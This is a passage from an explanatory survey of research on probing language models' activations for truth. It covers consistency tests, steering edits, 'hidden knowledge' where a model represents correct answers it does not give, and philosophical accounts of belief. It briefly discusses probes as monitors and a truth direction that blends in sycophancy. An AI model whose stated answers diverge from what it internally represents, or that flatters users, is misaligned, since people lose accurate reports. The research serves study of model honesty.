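Coherence requires a probe's scores to be logically consistent. If the probe scores a statement as true, it should score the negation as false and a rewording as true. It should also score "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" as accurately as it scores either half. Researchers can test consistency without knowing the answers. For example, a probe should score exactly one of "the number of stars is even" and "the number of stars is odd" as true. Early probes failed on statements containing "not", but probes from the middle layers of better models mostly pass. Poulis and colleagues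 found that probes could separate true from false conjunctions about two cities almost perfectly. But they trained those probes on conjunctions, so the result doesn't show that a probe's score for a conjunction is consistent with its scores for the parts.

A model's outputs can also be inconsistent with each other. If a model gives an event a 60% chance but rejects a bet that pays 2 for every 1 staked, it turns down an average gain of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 per 1 staked. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that such conflicts are much less common in the most capable models. In weaker models, answers to differently framed questions can sometimes be read as one underlying estimate expressed on different scales. The paper also reports that a model's apparent beliefs change as it reasons, so a probability from the start of a reply may not match them by the end.

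Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects. This standard mainly serves the people doing the decoding. A model might track truth in a different way for each subject, but then nobody could decode its beliefs on a new subject. The evidence is mixed. Ying and colleagues extracted several general directions, and the accuracy of the best one ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on scenarios about insider trading, though that direction classifies a requested falsehood as honest. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. The probes rarely did better than a simple measure based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens, except between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts.

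*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applied all four standards. In large models, it found strong accuracy, moderate coherence and, with varied training data, directions that worked across subjects. Changing activations along these directions reliably changed what the models did. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads, the separate parts of an attention layer. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some philosophical accounts, such as those that define a belief by a fairly simple role. How well the results support this conclusion depends on the fourth standard, use, because changing activations can alter behaviour without altering anything that works as a belief.

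### Editing the activations

In an early test of whether models use the truth they represent, Marks and Tegmark asked models whether statements were true or false and altered the activations along a truth direction before the models answered. The edits could make a model treat a false statement as true, or a true one as false. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues identified attention heads related to truthfulness and shifted those heads' activations while the model answered TruthfulQA questions. Ravfogel and colleagues summarise the effect as nudging the model towards truthful answers.

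These experiments show that such directions can affect output. But answering "true" or "false" is a narrow kind of behaviour, and an edit might change how readily the model answers "true" without changing the facts it has stored. On TruthfulQA, an edit could also raise the score by making the model more likely to contradict the question.

Herrmann and Levinstein describe a more demanding test. A model has to advise someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers edit its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" to make it register as less true. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that representation works as a premise in its advice. It is harder to check how a model uses a belief than how it uses a representation of grammar. If researchers change the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should predict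 "is" instead of "are". With a belief, the expected change depends on what else the model is doing, since an honest adviser and a deceptive one need the same facts but give opposite advice.

Ying and colleagues tested whether truth directions affect answers to ordinary factual questions. They took 1,024 questions from a checked version of SimpleQA and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They then added a truth direction to the activations at one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and measured the change in

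log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer).

Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the difference in log probability between correct and wrong answers by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If the correct answer was originally twice as probable as the wrong one, the specific directions would make it 2.10 times as probable and the general direction 1.86 times. The specific directions made wrong answers less probable and left the probability of correct ones unchanged.

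The edits had the largest effects, about +0.10 and −0.11, on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer. They had almost no effect where it favoured the wrong one. The edits therefore strengthened or weakened existing preferences and rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one.

Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be a blend of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. If so, a probe could use the general direction to monitor a model that doesn't use it. But the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm on these questions. Including sycophancy in the blend could be a simpler explanation for the harm, so the result doesn't rule out a cleaner general direction that the model does use.

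### Right answers that models don't give

Orgad and colleagues looked for cases where a model represents the right answer but gives a wrong one. They placed their probes on the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, this gave an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the reply and 0.75 for the best measure based on output probabilities.

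They next had the model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose among the answers. This made little difference on questions the model usually got right. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer, wavered between two answers or gave many different ones. These groups had the most room for improvement because the researchers had defined them by the model's mistakes, but choosing the model's most frequent answer did not produce the same gains.

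Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made the comparison more precise. They define a model's knowledge of a fact, relative to some way of scoring answers, as

K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all such pairs).

A model has *hidden knowledge* if a score based on its activations gives a higher average K than any score based on its output probabilities. The table shows how this works for one question given to Gemma 2 9B, about which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

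| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| *Pairs in the right order* | | *3 of 8* | *5 of 8* | *8 of 8* |

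Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions about who married whom, who wrote a book, who made a product and which label released a record. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best output-based K, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma.

On 9% of questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but when the researchers added it to the list of answers, the probe ranked it above every wrong one. Similarly, people sometimes can't recall a name but recognise it at once.

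The hidden knowledge was less useful for choosing what to say. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. A perfect judge would have reached 44.3% with the same samples, so the probe missed many correct answers that were already there. Adding correct answers to the samples where they were missing raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%.

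A perfect ranking also doesn't require high scores for the correct answers, because K measures only whether they score higher than the incorrect ones, by any margin. In the table, the probe ranks all the correct answers first but gives even "Volvo Buses" a score below 0.5, and it scores "Volvo" only slightly above "BMW Group". Someone who thought Volvo Buses was the most likely maker, at less than even odds, would have a best guess but would not be entitled to assert it flatly.

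### How much is really hidden?

In September 2026, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli argued in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that much of this knowledge is not hidden. They asked Alibaba's Qwen3 models whether each of 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from its premises. The smallest model always answered "YES", so it was right half the time, but a probe separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96.

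The smallest model always scored "YES" above "NO" as the next token, but usually by a wider margin when the conclusion was valid. The researchers therefore counted an answer as "YES" only if the margin exceeded about 2.93, a threshold they set using a separate set of arguments. The threshold alone raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The table gives the results for three model sizes.

| Parameters | Correct replies | AUROC of the lead of "YES" | AUROC of the probe | Correct with a new threshold |
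|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 81.0% |
| 4 billion | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 92.7% |
| 8 billion | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 94.2% |

The output scores already contained most of what the probe found, and nearly all of it in the larger models. The largest model lost accuracy mainly because 113 of its replies contained neither "YES" nor "NO". Showing the smallest model four worked examples had almost the same effect as the new threshold. The smallest model's bias towards "YES" did not come from preference training, since its base version had the same bias.

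The probe was also partly detecting plausibility. Probes still reached an AUROC of 0.82 with the premises removed. When the invalid conclusions used the same words as the valid one with the roles swapped, the AUROC was 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them. So the model had checked the logic to some extent, but a high overall score exaggerated how much.

A probe did find some information that the output scores lacked. On the 82 trials that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong, the probe recovered the right verdict 63% of the time.

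A misplaced threshold can't explain what Gekhman and colleagues found, because adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change how the answers rank. But their probe was trained on labelled answers to questions about the same four kinds of fact, while the output scores had no such training. Part of the gap between the probe and the output scores may therefore come from that training, not from access to the activations.

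*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such signals are specific to the model. The researchers trained probes to predict whether a model's answer would be right from its activations for the question alone. In most comparisons, probes using another model's activations predicted this about as well. Similarly, a teacher who knows which exam questions are hard can predict which ones a pupil will miss without knowing anything about that pupil.

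The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Ashuach and colleagues found that, on questions that only one model got right, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. This makes sense if success with facts depends on what a particular model has retained. It also bears on assertibility, which depends on the speaker's own grounds, because a probe that detects only that a question is easy hasn't found those grounds. But a question's difficulty can't explain how Orgad's and Gekhman's probes chose between two answers to the same question.

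A model may make some errors without internally representing that they are wrong. If it associates the B58 engine strongly enough with BMW, a mistake based on that association may leave no internal sign. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* reports that standard detectors fail on errors of this kind.

### What is the signal about?

Even a signal that meets all four standards might represent something other than truth, such as what appears in reliable documents. *Teleosemantic* theories offer a way to decide, because they hold that a signal's content depends on what selection favoured it for doing. A frog's visual system sends the same signal for a passing fly as for a small thrown pellet. Evolution favoured the signal because it led frogs to food, so on these theories it means roughly "food there" and is false when a pellet triggers it. This explains how a signal can be wrong, which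 must be possible for it to count as a belief.

In a language model, training plays the role of evolution. Next-token training keeps a signal if it improves predictions of text, which suggests that the signal is about text. If developers then reward accurate answers, the signal survives because it helps the model get facts right, and it may come to be about the world. The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière defend a view of this kind. Ravfogel and colleagues' small transformer fits the claim about next-token training. Its "true" attributes were the frequent ones, so frequency fully explains why its truth direction helped it predict text.

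The objection is that a training goal doesn't determine how a system meets it. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that evolution favours whatever spreads genes, yet people track the truth on some subjects because doing so helped their genes spread. Similarly, next-token training could favour a signal because it tracks facts, if the facts explain what people write. Frequency may be enough to explain why a model predicts a sentence that appears thousands of times in the corpus, but it can't explain how a model predicts the right total for a sum the corpus never contained. The model gets that total right by working out the sum, and the usefulness of that calculation depends on arithmetic as well as on what people write.

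The second half of the argument has a similar problem, because "feedback on accuracy" can mean several things. A program that adds up the numbers checks whether the sum is correct. An answer key copied from an encyclopedia checks whether the answer agrees with the encyclopedia, and a rater checks whether the answer seems right to her. By the theory's own reasoning, a signal that survives because raters approve of its results might represent what raters accept.

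Besides appealing to selection, Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models meet key conditions of theories on which a signal represents what it carries information about, what causes it, or what its structure mirrors. On some of these theories, a truth direction could have content about the world regardless of what the model's training rewarded.

The choice of theory affects what counts as a mistake. Suppose a truth direction marks as true a claim that experts accepted but later research refuted. The direction was correct if it represents what reliable writers say, but wrong if it represents what is true. Probing and editing the activations would give the same results in either case.
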